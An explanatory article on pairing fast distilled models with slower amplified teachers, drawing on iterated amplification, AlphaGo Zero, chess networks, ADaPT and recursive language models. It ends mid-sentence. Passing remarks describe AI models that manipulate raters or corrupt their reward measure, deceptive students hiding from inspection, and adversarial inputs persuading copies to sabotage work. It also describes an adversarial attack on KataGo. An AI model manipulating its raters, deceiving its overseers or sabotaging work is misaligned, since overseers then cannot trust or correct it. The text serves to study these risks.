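# Hybrid deployment of a fast distilled model and its slower amplified teacher

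## Amplified teachers, distilled students and the hybrid of the two

In hybrid deployment, a fast model answers most of an AI system's queries and a slower, more expensive process answers the rest. The fast model is usually trained to imitate the slow process. This training is called distillation, with the fast model as the student and the slow process as the teacher. Deferral means passing a query from the student to the teacher, and the deferral rate is the share of queries passed on. The arrangement saves money when the student is much cheaper than the teacher and usually right. Whether it is safe is a separate question, and it is especially important if the designers chose the slow process for its safety.

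That is the situation in iterated amplification, a training method that *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed for tasks too big for any person to do or judge. Machine learning needs a training signal, a measure of how well the system is doing. A program can count the score in a game of Go, and a person can label photographs correctly. But nobody can supply the right answer for the design of a transit system, or say with confidence that a proposed design is good. Developers could instead use something measurable, such as how satisfied users say they are, but a model that maximises reported satisfaction may learn to manipulate people into giving high ratings.

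### How a round of amplification works

Amplification means getting a better answer by combining many calls to a model. A person, H, receives a question Q and thinks of a subquestion whose answer would help. A copy of the model, X, answers it. H reads the answer, asks another subquestion, and after a fixed number of these writes a final answer A. H and the copies of X together make up the amplified teacher. X then learns to produce A directly from Q, by supervised learning on pairs of Q and A. In the next round, H gets better help from copies of the improved X and so gives better answers, which X then learns to imitate.

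OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) illustrates task splitting with network security. A person who cannot secure a large network alone can divide the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. Further splitting produces pieces that a person can do unaided, such as deciding whether one line of a log file looks suspicious.

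At first X's answers are random, so H can answer only questions that need no help. X learns to imitate those answers, which lets H answer slightly harder questions by breaking them into simple ones. As this repeats, the questions get harder and H shifts from answering to coordinating. Because people are slow, a second model learns to imitate H's part (choosing subquestions and combining the answers) and stands in for H when the system generates training data for X. If all goes well, a single answer from the final student approximates the work of an exponentially large team of copies of H. For example, if every question splits into five and the splitting goes six levels deep, the team answers close to 20,000 questions to settle one.

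All of this depends on H with several copies of X doing better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues point out that the margin can be small, since a student can still learn from a teacher that is only 10% better, even if the teamwork is inefficient. They also compare their method with the training of AlphaGo Zero, where a search through possible moves provides the amplification. But a Go program can learn from the result of the game, while in iterated amplification the goal is defined only by how H splits questions and combines the answers.

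### Why the teacher cannot answer everything

Even if the teacher is better than the student, it is too slow and expensive to use without training a student to imitate it. In the 2018 experiments, which used toy problems with a hand-written algorithm in H's place, one amplified answer took between 3 and 10 calls to each of the two models. Those calls covered only a single level of splitting, with an already trained X at the bottom. Each further level multiplies the number of calls, and a real person at the top adds wages and hours of waiting.

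In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Evan Hubinger (2020), then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls a proposal training competitive if a team with a reasonable lead could carry it out without losing that lead, and performance competitive if the finished system can do the jobs people want advanced AI to do. An assistant that needs thousands of calls per question would fail the second test for most everyday uses, however well it reasons, because users would go to a rival whose model answers in one pass. Distillation is the proposed solution, since the student is an ordinary model with ordinary running costs.

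The student is faster than its teacher but can be expected to be less accurate, for several reasons. The simplest is that it is a copy. In the one task for which Christiano and colleagues plotted the two separately, the student was always less accurate than the teacher. A second reason is that the student has to answer in one pass what the teacher works out over many. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2022 measurement by Press and others, who found that even when a language model got every subquestion right, it got the full question wrong about 40% of the time. This figure gives a rough idea of how much accuracy a single pass can lose, though a distilled student should do better because, unlike those models, it is trained to imitate a decomposed process.

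The designer also has to train the student on a set of questions broad enough to include both the ones people will ask and all the subquestions that arise in answering them. When the questions in use differ from those in training, which researchers call distribution shift, the student's answers become guesses at what its teacher would have output.

The last reason is that the student may reach the teacher's answers by an entirely different method. The splitting into subquestions serves only to generate training data, and the student may learn shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole. Christiano and colleagues count this as a strength, because splitting a problem into independent pieces can be much less efficient than considering it whole. It is a drawback for safety, however, because agreement between student and teacher on the training questions is weaker evidence about unusual questions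 if the two arrive at their answers differently. A commenter named Ofer, writing under the post *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, thought that making the distillation step safe was the hardest challenge of the approach. In one of the schemes that Hubinger reviews, the amplified teacher inspects the student for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour every time the imitation target changes, though he allows that a deceptive student might still hide.

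### The safety claims for amplification

Proponents want an amplified teacher because of properties they hope it has. Nobody has shown that a system doing real work has these properties, and OpenAI said its work was in the very early stages when it published the idea.

The first aim is to draw the training signal from steps a person endorses, leaving no external reward for the model to exploit. In *The spectrum* (2022), Ought, a non-profit research organisation that worked on splitting up reasoning tasks, argued that training on outcomes rewards whatever makes the outcome look good, and that a sufficiently capable system will eventually find it easier to corrupt the measurement than to do the job. If developers instead build a system from components whose roles they understand, and judge each component by how well it fills its role, there is no overall score to game. Ought called this safety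 by construction. It also conceded that end-to-end training, which tunes all the parts together for one final score, can almost always beat such a system on any single metric, and that the parts soon lose their separate meaning under this tuning. Developers therefore face commercial pressure from the start to give up the safety property. The 2018 experiments also leave open whether people can usefully split up real problems, because they used an algorithm in the person's place, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge.

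The second aim is a record that someone can inspect. An amplified answer comes with a transcript of the question, each subquestion, each subanswer and the conclusion. Reppert and colleagues at Ought built a tool that records every call in a language-model program, including runs with hundreds or thousands of calls, and displays the calls as a tree that a developer can open at any point. One program had to identify the placebo used in a medical trial. When it gave a wrong answer, a developer could see whether it had looked in the wrong section of the paper or had misread the right one. Repeatedly fixing the steps that failed raised accuracy on that task from 25% to 65%, and on two other question-answering tasks from 53% to 70% and from 38% to 69%.

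These studies are good evidence that a record helps people improve a system, but weaker evidence that it helps them catch a bad answer in deployment. The developers always had the correct answer to compare with, whereas in deployment they would have to spot the faulty step without it.

The third aim is to lower the failure rate by combining many calls. Combining them badly raises it. If ten calls each fail 1% of the time and any single failure spoils the chain, the chain fails 9.6% of the time. To lower the rate, the combination has to let the good calls outvote the bad one. If three copies each fail independently once in a million, and two sound copies can recognise each other's answers, the group fails only when at least two copies fail at once, about three times in a trillion. Christiano's post *Universality and Security Amplification* uses more cautious numbers for what it calls reliability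 amplification. In its example, a person has one destructive day in a million, and an ensemble of such people has one in a billion.

Voting doesn't help against an input that fools every copy, such as a clever argument that persuades each of them to sabotage the work. Christiano calls such an input an attack, and his answer, security amplification, is to split queries so finely that no copy sees enough of an attack to fall for it. To measure complexity, let μ(Q) be the probability that a sensible person, asked to make up a query at random, comes up with Q. The complexity of Q is then −log μ(Q), so contrived queries score high. If the simplest attack on an individual copy has complexity *a*, and the group can split any query more complex than some lower level *b*, then the group can keep splitting until every piece is simpler than *a* and therefore not an attack.

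The argument also needs subquestions to be simpler than their parent questions. A subquestion like "when did this event happen?" could come from many larger questions. Christiano supposes that the imagined person makes up half of all queries by first inventing a larger question and then choosing one of its *N* subquestions. Each possible parent then contributes at least 1/(2*N*) of its own probability to the subquestion. So the subquestion is more probable than its parent, and therefore simpler, if the parent has less than 1/(2*N*) of the combined probability of all possible parents. With 16 subquestions per question the limit is 1/32, so each subquestion must leave out about five bits of information about which parent it came from.

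Christiano says the definition of complexity cannot be the right one. He would feel fairly safe relying on a set of 10⁸ queries to contain no attack and quite unsafe with 10³⁰, but he does not know where between the two it becomes unsafe. Splitting tasks finely also destroys some abilities. For example, a group will translate a sentence badly if no member reads the whole sentence. A group can also behave badly even when each member behaves well. One member may ask what the user wants and another may ask which action best serves those wants, and these two innocuous steps together produce an optimiser pursuing an imperfect guess at the user's values.

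Even if all these hopes came true, most of the benefit would come from running the teacher's procedure. A student that answers in one pass leaves no transcript of subquestions, has no second copy to outvote it, and processes a hostile query all at once. Some of the teacher's good behaviour presumably carries over through the training data, which came from endorsed steps, but nothing in the student's operation enforces it.

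### Cascades and routers

The hybrid is meant to keep the teacher's procedure for hard queries while the student answers the easy ones. A similar division already appears in the training loop, where, as Hubinger notes, the model can stand in for the person when generating amplified answers, and does so more often when it is confident. Designers could also choose between student and teacher for each subquestion in the teacher's tree. Here the choice is made for whole queries in deployment, and there are two basic designs.

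A cascade runs the student on every query and calls the teacher if the student's answer seems unreliable. A router chooses between the two before either has run. The cascade has more information, because it can use the answer and the student's confidence in it. The router avoids generating a student answer that the system will discard, but it has to estimate difficulty from the query alone.

Let *s* be the cost of a student answer, *t* the cost of a teacher answer and *r* the deferral rate. In a cascade every query pays for the student and a fraction *r* pays for the teacher as well:

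average cost = *s* + *r* × *t*

In a router each query pays a small charge *g* for the routing decision and then for one model only:

average cost = *g* + (1 − *r*) × *s* + *r* × *t*

At the same deferral rate, the router is cheaper than the cascade if *g* is less than *r* × *s*. The difference matters a good deal when the teacher costs only three or four times as much as the student, but hardly at all when it costs hundreds of times as much, because *r* × *t* is then far larger than the other terms. Compared with running the teacher on everything, the cascade saves a fraction 1 − *r* − *s*/*t*, so the saving cannot exceed 1 − *r*, however cheap the student is.

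Harm needs a different sum. Let *p* be the share of harmful answers among those the system keeps from the student, and *q* the share among those the teacher gives to deferred queries. Over *n* queries,

expected harmful answers = *n* × [(1 − *r*) × *p* + *r* × *q*]

The first term counts undetected errors, which are harmful student answers that go out because nothing triggered a deferral. Because *p* is the harm rate on kept queries only, it can be low even for a student that does badly on hard questions, if the system reliably defers those questions. It can also be worryingly high for a student with an excellent overall record, if the student is confident when it does fail.

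A hybrid can reduce average compute while increasing the number of harmful answers, as an invented example shows. Suppose a student answer takes 1 unit of compute and a teacher answer takes 1,000, and a cascade runs the student on a million queries and defers 10% of them to the teacher. The average is 1 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 101 units per query, about 90% less than using the teacher alone. Suppose also that one in 100,000 of the student answers the cascade keeps is harmful, compared with one in 10 million teacher answers. The expected number of harmful answers is then about 9 from the 900,000 kept answers and 0.01 from the 100,000 deferred queries, which is about ninety times the 0.1 expected from the teacher alone.

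Deferring more queries seems the natural remedy. Below is its effect if the extra deferrals are no better targeted at the harmful answers, so that *p* stays the same.

| Deferral rate | Average cost | Saving | Harmful answers per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 101 | 90% | 9.0 |
| 50% | 501 | 50% | 5.1 |
| 90% | 901 | 10% | 1.1 |
| Teacher only | 1,000 | none | 0.1 |

At a deferral rate of 90%, the saving has nearly gone and the hybrid still does about eleven times as much harm as the teacher. For the original hybrid to come within a factor of two of the teacher's harm, *p*, the rate of harmful answers among those kept, would have to fall from one in 100,000 to about one in 4.7 million. Only a rule that specifically picks out the dangerous queries can do that.

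The saving therefore depends on the average query, while safety depends on rare ones. How much the rare ones matter depends on the application. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, distinguish low-stakes settings, where no single action is catastrophic and good average performance is enough, from high-stakes settings, where worst-case performance matters. Nine bad film recommendations in a million would do little harm. The formula above gives all harmful answers the same weight, but in a high-stakes setting a single one might outweigh everything the hybrid saved.

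Rare failures are also much harder to measure than costs. A trial of 10,000 queries would measure the deferral rate in the example to within about 0.6 percentage points at 95% confidence, which is precise enough for a budget. The same trial would include no harmful kept answers about nine times in ten. To show with the same confidence that the kept answers were as safe as the teacher's, a tester would need to check about 30 million of them and find none harmful.

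## Go: a network that plays worse without its search

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind built in 2017, contains both a student and an amplified teacher. The student is a neural network that can choose a move in a single pass. The teacher is the same network combined with a tree search, which explores more than a thousand continuations before each move and runs the network on every new position. The search picks better moves than the network does alone. For distillation, the developers train the network to predict the search's choices, and the improved network then makes the next search stronger. DeepMind (2017) described the program as its own teacher. Because the same network can play with or without the search, game results show how much weaker the student is without it.

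### One training cycle

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, published in *Nature*, describe the whole cycle. It begins with the best network so far playing 25,000 games against itself. For any board position the network produces a probability for each legal move and a value, which is its estimate of who will win. Before each move the program runs 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds. A simulation starts from the current position and works down a tree of possible continuations, at each step taking the move with the highest total of Q and U. Q is the average value of the positions already reached through that move. U is a bonus for moves that the network rates highly and the search has seldom tried:

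U = *c* × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

Here P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, "total visits" is the number of tries across all moves from that position, and *c* is a constant. When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network evaluates it once, and the search adds the result to the average for every move on the path to it.

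After 1,600 simulations, each legal move has a visit count. The search returns more often to moves that still look good after further simulations, so these counts are usually a better guide than the network's original probabilities. For the first 30 moves of a game, the program picks moves at random in proportion to their counts to keep the games varied. After that, it plays the most visited move. For every position it stores the board, the search's move probabilities π, and the game's winner *z*, scored as +1 or −1 from the perspective of the player to move.

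Training then draws positions at random from the latest 500,000 games and adjusts the network to reduce

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first part moves the value *v* towards the real result of the game. The second moves the network's probabilities *p* towards the search's preferences, which is the distillation step. Every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the current best. If it wins more than 55%, it takes over the self-play and the cycle starts again. Both networks play these games with a full search, so no step in the cycle checks how well a network plays alone.

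To save computation during the cycle, the program also resigns games that look lost, with the threshold set so that fewer than 5% of resigned games were winnable. To measure this, it plays one game in ten to the end, even if the game looks lost. The operator of a hybrid could run a similar audit by sending the teacher a random sample of the queries that the student would have answered alone. The audit would catch common mistakes quickly, but detecting one-in-a-million failures would require a very large sample.

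### The gap in playing strength

DeepMind trained its final version for 40 days on 29 million self-play games and then rated it in a tournament. The network alone reached an Elo rating of 3,055. With its search and five seconds per move, the program reached 5,185.

Under the Elo system, a player rated *d* points below an opponent is expected to win a fraction 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)) of their games. A player rated 200 points higher wins about three games in four. At a gap of 2,130 points, the network alone would win about one game in 211,000. The exact figure means little, because nobody played that many games and the estimate relies on a chain of results against programs of intermediate strength, but in practice the network would never win.

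The 2017 network was still a strong player without search. AlphaGo Fan, the program that beat the European champion in 2015, scored 3,144 in the same tournament using a search that ran on 176 graphics processors. A single pass through the network was almost as good as that full amplified system from two years earlier. But the finished AlphaGo Zero searches before every move, including the obvious ones, and DeepMind used the network alone only as a comparison.

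### Chess networks that play without a search

Since then several groups have tried to build chess networks good enough to do without a search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took ten million human games and had Stockfish, a leading chess engine, rate every legal move in every position, which produced 15.3 billion examples. They trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict these ratings. To play, the network rates each legal move and picks the best. It reached 2,299 Elo in their tournament, against 2,711 for the version of Stockfish that had labelled the data. The gap implies that the network would score about 8.5% of the points in a match against its teacher, counting a draw as half a point. Ruoss and colleagues concluded that perfect distillation was still beyond reach.

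The same network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues called grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs there. They suggest three possible reasons for the gap: people resign lost games that a program would keep playing, ratings from the two pools of players are hard to compare, and programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" for networks of this kind because nobody has tested them in slow games. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) uses the word for a network from the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero and reports a 5–0 result against one player rated above 2,100, which is far too little evidence for that label.

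The player built by Ruoss and colleagues also uses some search. In completely won positions, many moves earn the top score, so the player can keep switching between plans and fail to win. To prevent this, they consulted Stockfish whenever the network rated all of its five best moves above 99%, and played Stockfish's choice if its evaluation confirmed those ratings. This makes the system a hybrid to a small degree, deferring to Stockfish in the positions where the student predicts the highest chance of winning.

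Newer networks have improved on these results, though slowly. The ratings that follow all use the 2,299 of Ruoss and colleagues' network as their reference point. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) reported 2,347 for a network that chooses its move in a single pass, and 2,385 for the same network when it evaluates the position after each legal move. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) raised these figures to 2,374 and 2,466. Miłosz and colleagues then tuned the 2026 network further by having it play itself without a search, and gained at most about 17 points, give or take about 8.

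The engines that search also improved, because the teacher uses the student network in its search. When Monroe and colleagues replaced an older network with the new one, single-pass play rose by 278 points, and Leela's strength with a search rose by more than 100. Leela versions using the new networks beat Stockfish in several online tournaments. The gap between network and search narrowed, though part of the narrowing may only reflect how often very strong engines draw with each other.

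The gap can still be very wide. The model in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (September 2026) is rated 1,658 without search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, which take under five seconds on a consumer graphics card. In the table below, only the AlphaZero and Leela ratings can be compared with each other, because they come from the same tournament and the other two rows each use their own scale.

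| Program | Network alone | With search | Network's expected share of points | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | 5,185 | 1 in 211,000 | Silver and colleagues |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,777 | 2,470 | 1.8% | Ruoss and colleagues |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,858 | 3.7% | Ruoss and colleagues |
| Self-play chess model, 2026 | 1,658 | 3,251 | 1 in 9,600 | *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* |

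The gap depends heavily on how long the search runs. AlphaZero and Leela had only 400 simulations per move in these tests. Longer searches bring diminishing returns, and in the 2026 system the last tenfold increase added just 137 points. A long search also does not make up for a weak network. The developers distilled the 2026 model into a much smaller one, which reached only 2,873 points with 100,000 searches, less than the original achieves with 10,000.

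For a hybrid, it also matters which positions the student gets wrong. Miłosz and colleagues tested the 2026 Chessformer network on positions with a forced checkmate. Choosing moves in a single pass, it solved 99.9% of the mates in one move, 92.6% of those in three and 58.0% of those in five. Its errors are therefore concentrated in positions that need deep calculation, which is encouraging for any hybrid that can recognise those positions.

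Miłosz and colleagues give two reasons why copying a search is a poor way to learn to play without one. First, the search's visit counts record where it looked, which is only a rough guide to the best move for a player that cannot look ahead. Second, the training games come from players that search, so a weaker player without search soon reaches kinds of positions that were rare in the training data. Training directly on hard cases can also weaken ordinary play. When they trained a network further on chess puzzles alone, its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but it lost 258 Elo points in ordinary play.

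### Searching longer only in hard positions

A game program can act as a hybrid by varying the length of its search, stopping early in easy positions and continuing in hard ones. *Learning to Stop* (2020) does this with extra networks that estimate how likely further search is to change the chosen move. One bases its estimate on the position alone, and another on the state of the search at set checkpoints. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the search ends and the program plays the best move found so far.

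Judging the position alone cut the average number of simulations to 79% of the usual number, with a win rate of about 50%. Adding one checkpoint, after 160, 400 or 800 simulations, cut the average to between 67% and 71% and kept the win rate above 46.5%, a loss of less than about 24 Elo points. With all three checkpoints the average fell to 59%, equivalent to a search about 1.7 times as fast. The saved simulations can also be used to play better. At a similar average number of simulations, one version won 61.4% of its games against the ordinary program.

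The paper also compares its learned rule with an older one called STOP, which ends a search once no other move can overtake the leader. The learned rule and STOP together achieved a 48.5% win rate with an average of 555 simulations, while the ordinary program with STOP needed 964 to exceed 48%. Tournament engines manage their time similarly. Leela can stop early when no other move can overtake its leading one, and Stockfish searches longer when its best move keeps changing or its evaluation drops.

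These savings are modest compared with the thousandfold or greater difference between one network pass and a full search, but they barely reduce average strength. However, all these rules use the longer search as their standard of correctness. They save time where more searching wouldn't change the move, including positions where a full search would make the same mistake.

### Mistakes that searching corrects, and mistakes that it repeats

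Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that Leela's network would choose at each stage of its internal calculation. In many puzzles the network found the winning move partway through and then switched to a safer one by the end, often when the winning move was a sacrifice. But in 97% of these cases, the network's own value estimate was higher after the winning move than after the move it chose. A teacher that searches both moves can use these estimates to overrule the student network's first preference. Sandmann and colleagues report that the search-based training target would put almost all its weight on the winning move.

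The search can only do this if it tries the neglected move, which the network also influences. Suppose a certain win scores +1 and a certain loss −1, the search's top-rated move scores 0.5, untried moves start at 0, and *c* in the bonus formula is 1. If the network gives the neglected move a probability of 1%, the search first tries it after about 2,700 simulations. At 0.1%, it takes about 250,000. During self-play, AlphaGo Zero adds random noise to the network's move probabilities to make the search more likely to try neglected moves, but this helps only in positions that self-play reaches.

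A false value estimate is harder to correct, because the search uses the same network to evaluate the positions at the ends of its lines. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found such an error in KataGo, a leading open-source program trained in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero. They trained an attacker against a fixed copy of KataGo, and it learned to let KataGo surround a small group, then gradually surround the ring of stones KataGo had built. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. The attacker loses to human amateurs in ordinary play, and strong human players have learned to use the trick themselves.

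The attacker won almost every game when KataGo used little or no search, and the great majority at settings where KataGo is far stronger than any human. Much longer searches reduced the attacker's success, because a search that reads far enough ahead eventually reaches the capture, but the attacker still won more often than it lost. The extra computation helped KataGo far less than the thousands of Elo points it adds in normal play would suggest.

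*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the attack, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of network. Some stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat every defended program, mostly with variations on the ring. Because changing the type of network didn't fix the weakness, it seems to come more from the training process than from one network design. In self-play, a program learns from the positions its own style produces, so a program that never tries to build this trap seldom has to recognise it. The weakness persisted through millions of games, even though each had an objective winner to learn from.

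Outvoting a bad copy, as in the earlier example of three copies, works only if the copies fail independently. KataGo's search evaluates thousands of positions, but its evaluations of the ring fail together. In the earlier formula for expected harm, the teacher's failure rate on deferred queries, *q*, is then close to the student's failure rate on the queries it keeps, *p*, so deferring more of these positions gains little. A stopping rule may not even trigger the longer search, because the network is confident and the search agrees with it. A separately trained teacher would help only if it made different mistakes. The ring attack also works on other Go programs trained by self-play, though less reliably, and language models tend to share failures too.

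## Splitting a question only when the direct answer fails

A hybrid system can also choose between a fast answer and a slow one many times within a single query. The student answers the question first, and the system uses that answer if it seems reliable. Otherwise the system splits the question and makes the same choice for each subquestion. Some parts of a hard question may then take one pass while others go through several rounds of splitting. This hybrid is the closest to iterated amplification, because its teacher is the student plus a procedure for splitting questions and combining answers.

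### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five toy problems. In each, X received a random set of facts and had to answer questions about them:

- where an item ends up after dozens of repeats of the same shuffle
- the value of a variable in a chain of 64 definitions
- the sum of a function over all inputs that match a pattern
- the shortest distance between two points in a network of 64
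- the label of the cluster that a point belongs to

Ordinary algorithms solve all five problems, but OpenAI says the researchers pretended not to know these algorithms. In the shuffle problem, for example, H finds where an item lands after 20 shuffles by asking X where it lands after 10, and then where the item in that position lands after another 10. X answers each subquestion in one pass. H can also look up single facts, such as where one shuffle sends an item, and these look-ups are always correct.

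X became about as accurate as a model trained directly on correct answers, but it needed modestly more training steps and about twice the computation per question. Training X took between 6,000 and 24,000 queries to H per problem, far fewer than the tens of millions of correct answers used to train the other model.

These experiments did not test a hybrid, because X answered every question in one pass after training. Christiano and colleagues say that splitting questions all the way down would have been inefficient on all five problems. Their results do show how errors build up. On the shuffle problem, the teacher was slightly less accurate at any given depth than X was one level shallower, because each teacher answer relied on several answers from X. This happened even though the problems were unusually tidy, with H always splitting the question correctly and every question having one right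 answer.

### ADaPT: splitting after a reported failure

*ADaPT* (Prasad, Koller and colleagues, 2023) splits a task only when a direct attempt fails. A language model called the executor first attempts the whole task, taking actions and reading the results. It is prompted to finish with "task completed" or "task failed". If it reports failure or runs out of steps, a second model called the planner writes a short plan, usually of three to five steps. The planner joins the steps with AND if all of them must succeed, or with OR if the system should try each one only after the previous one fails. The executor attempts each step as a new task, and the planner writes a new plan for any step that fails, down to a fixed depth limit.

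One of ADaPT's examples is the instruction to put a clean mug on a desk in an unfamiliar house. If the executor fails, the planner splits the task into finding a mug, cleaning it and putting it on the desk. Finding the mug could take one look or a long search, and nobody can tell which in advance. ADaPT splits that step into alternatives, such as trying the countertop, the cabinet or the drawer, only if the executor fails to find a mug. ADaPT is a cascade applied to each step as well as to the whole task.

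Prasad and colleagues tested ADaPT with GPT-3.5 on ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household; WebShop, a simulated online shop with over a million products; and TextCraft, a crafting game they wrote. The table gives the share of tasks completed.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executor alone | 43.3% | 32% | 19% |
| Detailed plan written in advance | 43.3% | 17% | 27% |
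| Several attempts at the whole task | 47.8% | 30% | 15% |
| Several attempts with written self-criticism | 57.5% | 35% | 32% |
| ADaPT | 71.6% | 44% | 52% |

ADaPT made about as many model calls as the two methods that repeat the whole task, so its advantage comes from using them on the steps that failed. Planning everything in advance did worse on WebShop than having no plan. ADaPT also split harder tasks more deeply. On TextCraft recipes with two levels of ingredients, it raised success from 26.9% to 78.2%, and its successful runs averaged 1.9 levels of splitting, counting the first attempt as one. On recipes with three levels of ingredients, it raised success from 1.8% to 38.7%, and its successful runs averaged 2.8 levels of splitting.

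These are single runs on 100 to 200 tasks, so the 12-point gain on WebShop could be partly luck. The gains on the other two benchmarks are too large for that.

In one test, LLaMA-2-70B, a weaker model, acted as executor while GPT-3.5 wrote the plans. Success on a set of ALFWorld development tasks rose from 20.4% to 43.3%. This resembles pairing a cheap student with an expensive teacher, except that the teacher only writes the plans and the student carries them out.

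ADaPT depends on the executor detecting its own failures. In ALFWorld and TextCraft, the executor overestimated its success rate only slightly, since the player either has the item or doesn't. In WebShop, where a product can partially match a request, its estimate was more than 30 percentage points too high. The true success rate was about 44%, so roughly two in five of the tasks it reported as complete were not. ADaPT never split those tasks further, because it calls the planner only when the executor reports a failure.

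### Models that call themselves

More recent systems let the model decide whether to split a question. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store a long prompt as a variable in a Python session instead of feeding it to the model. The model writes code to look at parts of the text and can call a language model on any of them, using a loop to make thousands of calls. These calls go to an ordinary model when the depth limit is one, but a higher limit gives each called model its own session, where it can make further calls.

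The main experiments used GPT-5 as the top-level model and the cheaper GPT-5-mini for the sub-calls. The OOLONG test requires the model to classify nearly every entry in a long list and then count the results. OOLONG-Pairs asks about pairs of entries, so the work grows with the square of the list's length. Costs are averages per question.

| Setting | OOLONG score | Cost | OOLONG-Pairs score | Cost |
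|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 directly | 44.0 | $0.14 | 0.1 | $0.16 |
| Python session, no calls | 36.0 | $0.37 | 43.9 | $0.69 |
| Calls one level deep | 56.0 | $0.43 | 58.0 | $0.33 |
| Up to two levels | 56.5 | $1.10 | 65.5 | $0.33 |
| Up to three levels | 58.0 | $0.51 | 76.0 | $0.39 |

On OOLONG, one level of recursive calls gave most of the improvement at about three times the cost of a direct answer. On OOLONG-Pairs, each extra level helped, though that test has only 20 questions. With a different model, Qwen3-Coder, a second level cut the OOLONG score from 48.0 to 26.0. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to Qwen3-Coder's frequent syntax errors, which spread to the calls below as recursion deepens.

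Costs varied widely between runs. The median recursive run cost less than the median direct answer, but a few runs where an answer was hard to find pushed the average above it. At two levels on OOLONG, the standard deviation was $3.25, about three times the average. Zhang and colleagues leave the problem of rapidly rising call costs to future work.

A model can also split a problem badly. On a set of long reasoning problems, recursion raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 38.7% to 50.6%, and its chess score from 36.6% to 93.0%. But its score fell from 26.0% to 5.6% in mathematics and from 40.4% to 11.0% in computer science. Hints on how to split the problems raised those two scores to 32.0% and 46.0%, slightly above the scores for direct answers.

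Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated two of the tests with other models and found that recursion lowered accuracy on easy questions. When DeepSeek v3.2 answered directly, it found a phrase hidden in a long text every time, compared with 85% of the time with one level of recursive calls and 70% with two. The average time per question rose from 3.6 seconds to 89.3 with one level and 344.5 with two. Kimi K2, which already scored 86.6% on OOLONG when answering directly, fell to 60.0% with one level and 55.0% with two.

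Wang ran 20 questions once per setting, so the last of those drops amounts to about one answer. The study's best result for recursion is also doubtful. DeepSeek's OOLONG score rose from 0% to 42.1% with one level of calls, but Wang notes that in an early run that scored zero, the model had found the answers and written them in the wrong format. The slowdown, however, is too large to be sampling noise, and it happened on questions the model could already answer directly.

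Given these results, the central problem is deciding when to split a question, and many systems leave that decision to a line in the prompt. The prompt in *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) includes the instruction "Answer simple questions directly" but no measure of what counts as simple. In *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (2025), Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues have the model decide whether to split a problem before it attempts an answer. It either lists subproblems or outputs "This is a unit problem", and a unit problem then gets a direct answer. The model makes this choice at every level of the tree, much as a router would.

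One test of splitting had Llama 3 70B pick out one letter from each word in a list and join the letters. For comparison, the same model wrote out its reasoning several times and chose the most consistent answer, which took a similar amount of computation. With worked examples of the task in the prompt, splitting didn't help on lists of fewer than 20 words, but began to do better somewhere between 20 and 50. On a harder task, replacing words with their lengths and reversing the list, splitting started to help between five and seven words. A good rule for splitting therefore has to depend on the kind of task as well as its size.

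Training can improve the decision. Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, trained models by reinforcement learning to hand parts of a task to copies of themselves. Each copy receives

reward = own success + λ × share of its subtasks that succeeded

and the second term is zero if it creates no subtasks. After training on crafting tasks of medium depth, a small model could solve much deeper ones, with up to ten levels of delegation. Where subtasks could run in parallel, it finished up to 2.5 times sooner than a single agent.

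The reward includes no penalty for computation, so it doesn't teach the model to save any. When λ is above zero, it favours splitting. With λ = 0.4, the value used for long documents, a correct direct answer receives a reward of 1, while a correct answer built from successful subtasks receives 1.4. Gandhi and colleagues set λ to zero in the crafting experiments because that model already delegated often enough to learn from it. Designers using this method for a hybrid would probably want to add a penalty for each call.

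Distillation can also teach a model to split questions. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small model, on 1,000 recordings of Qwen3-Coder working recursively. Its scores when working recursively rose by a median of 28%, and it ran more than three times faster because it made fewer mistakes. Unlike the student in the 2018 experiments, this model still splits questions when people use it, so its answers come with a record of the steps.

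### How much computation the tree needs

Let *b* be the number of subquestions in each split, and let *p* be the deferral rate, which here means the chance that the system splits a question instead of using the direct answer. The tree starts with one question at level 0. With probability *p* it splits into *b* subquestions, so level 1 contains *pb* questions on average. Each of these splits with probability *p* in turn, so level 2 contains (*pb*)² and level *i* contains (*pb*)^*i*. If the system can split down to level *L*,

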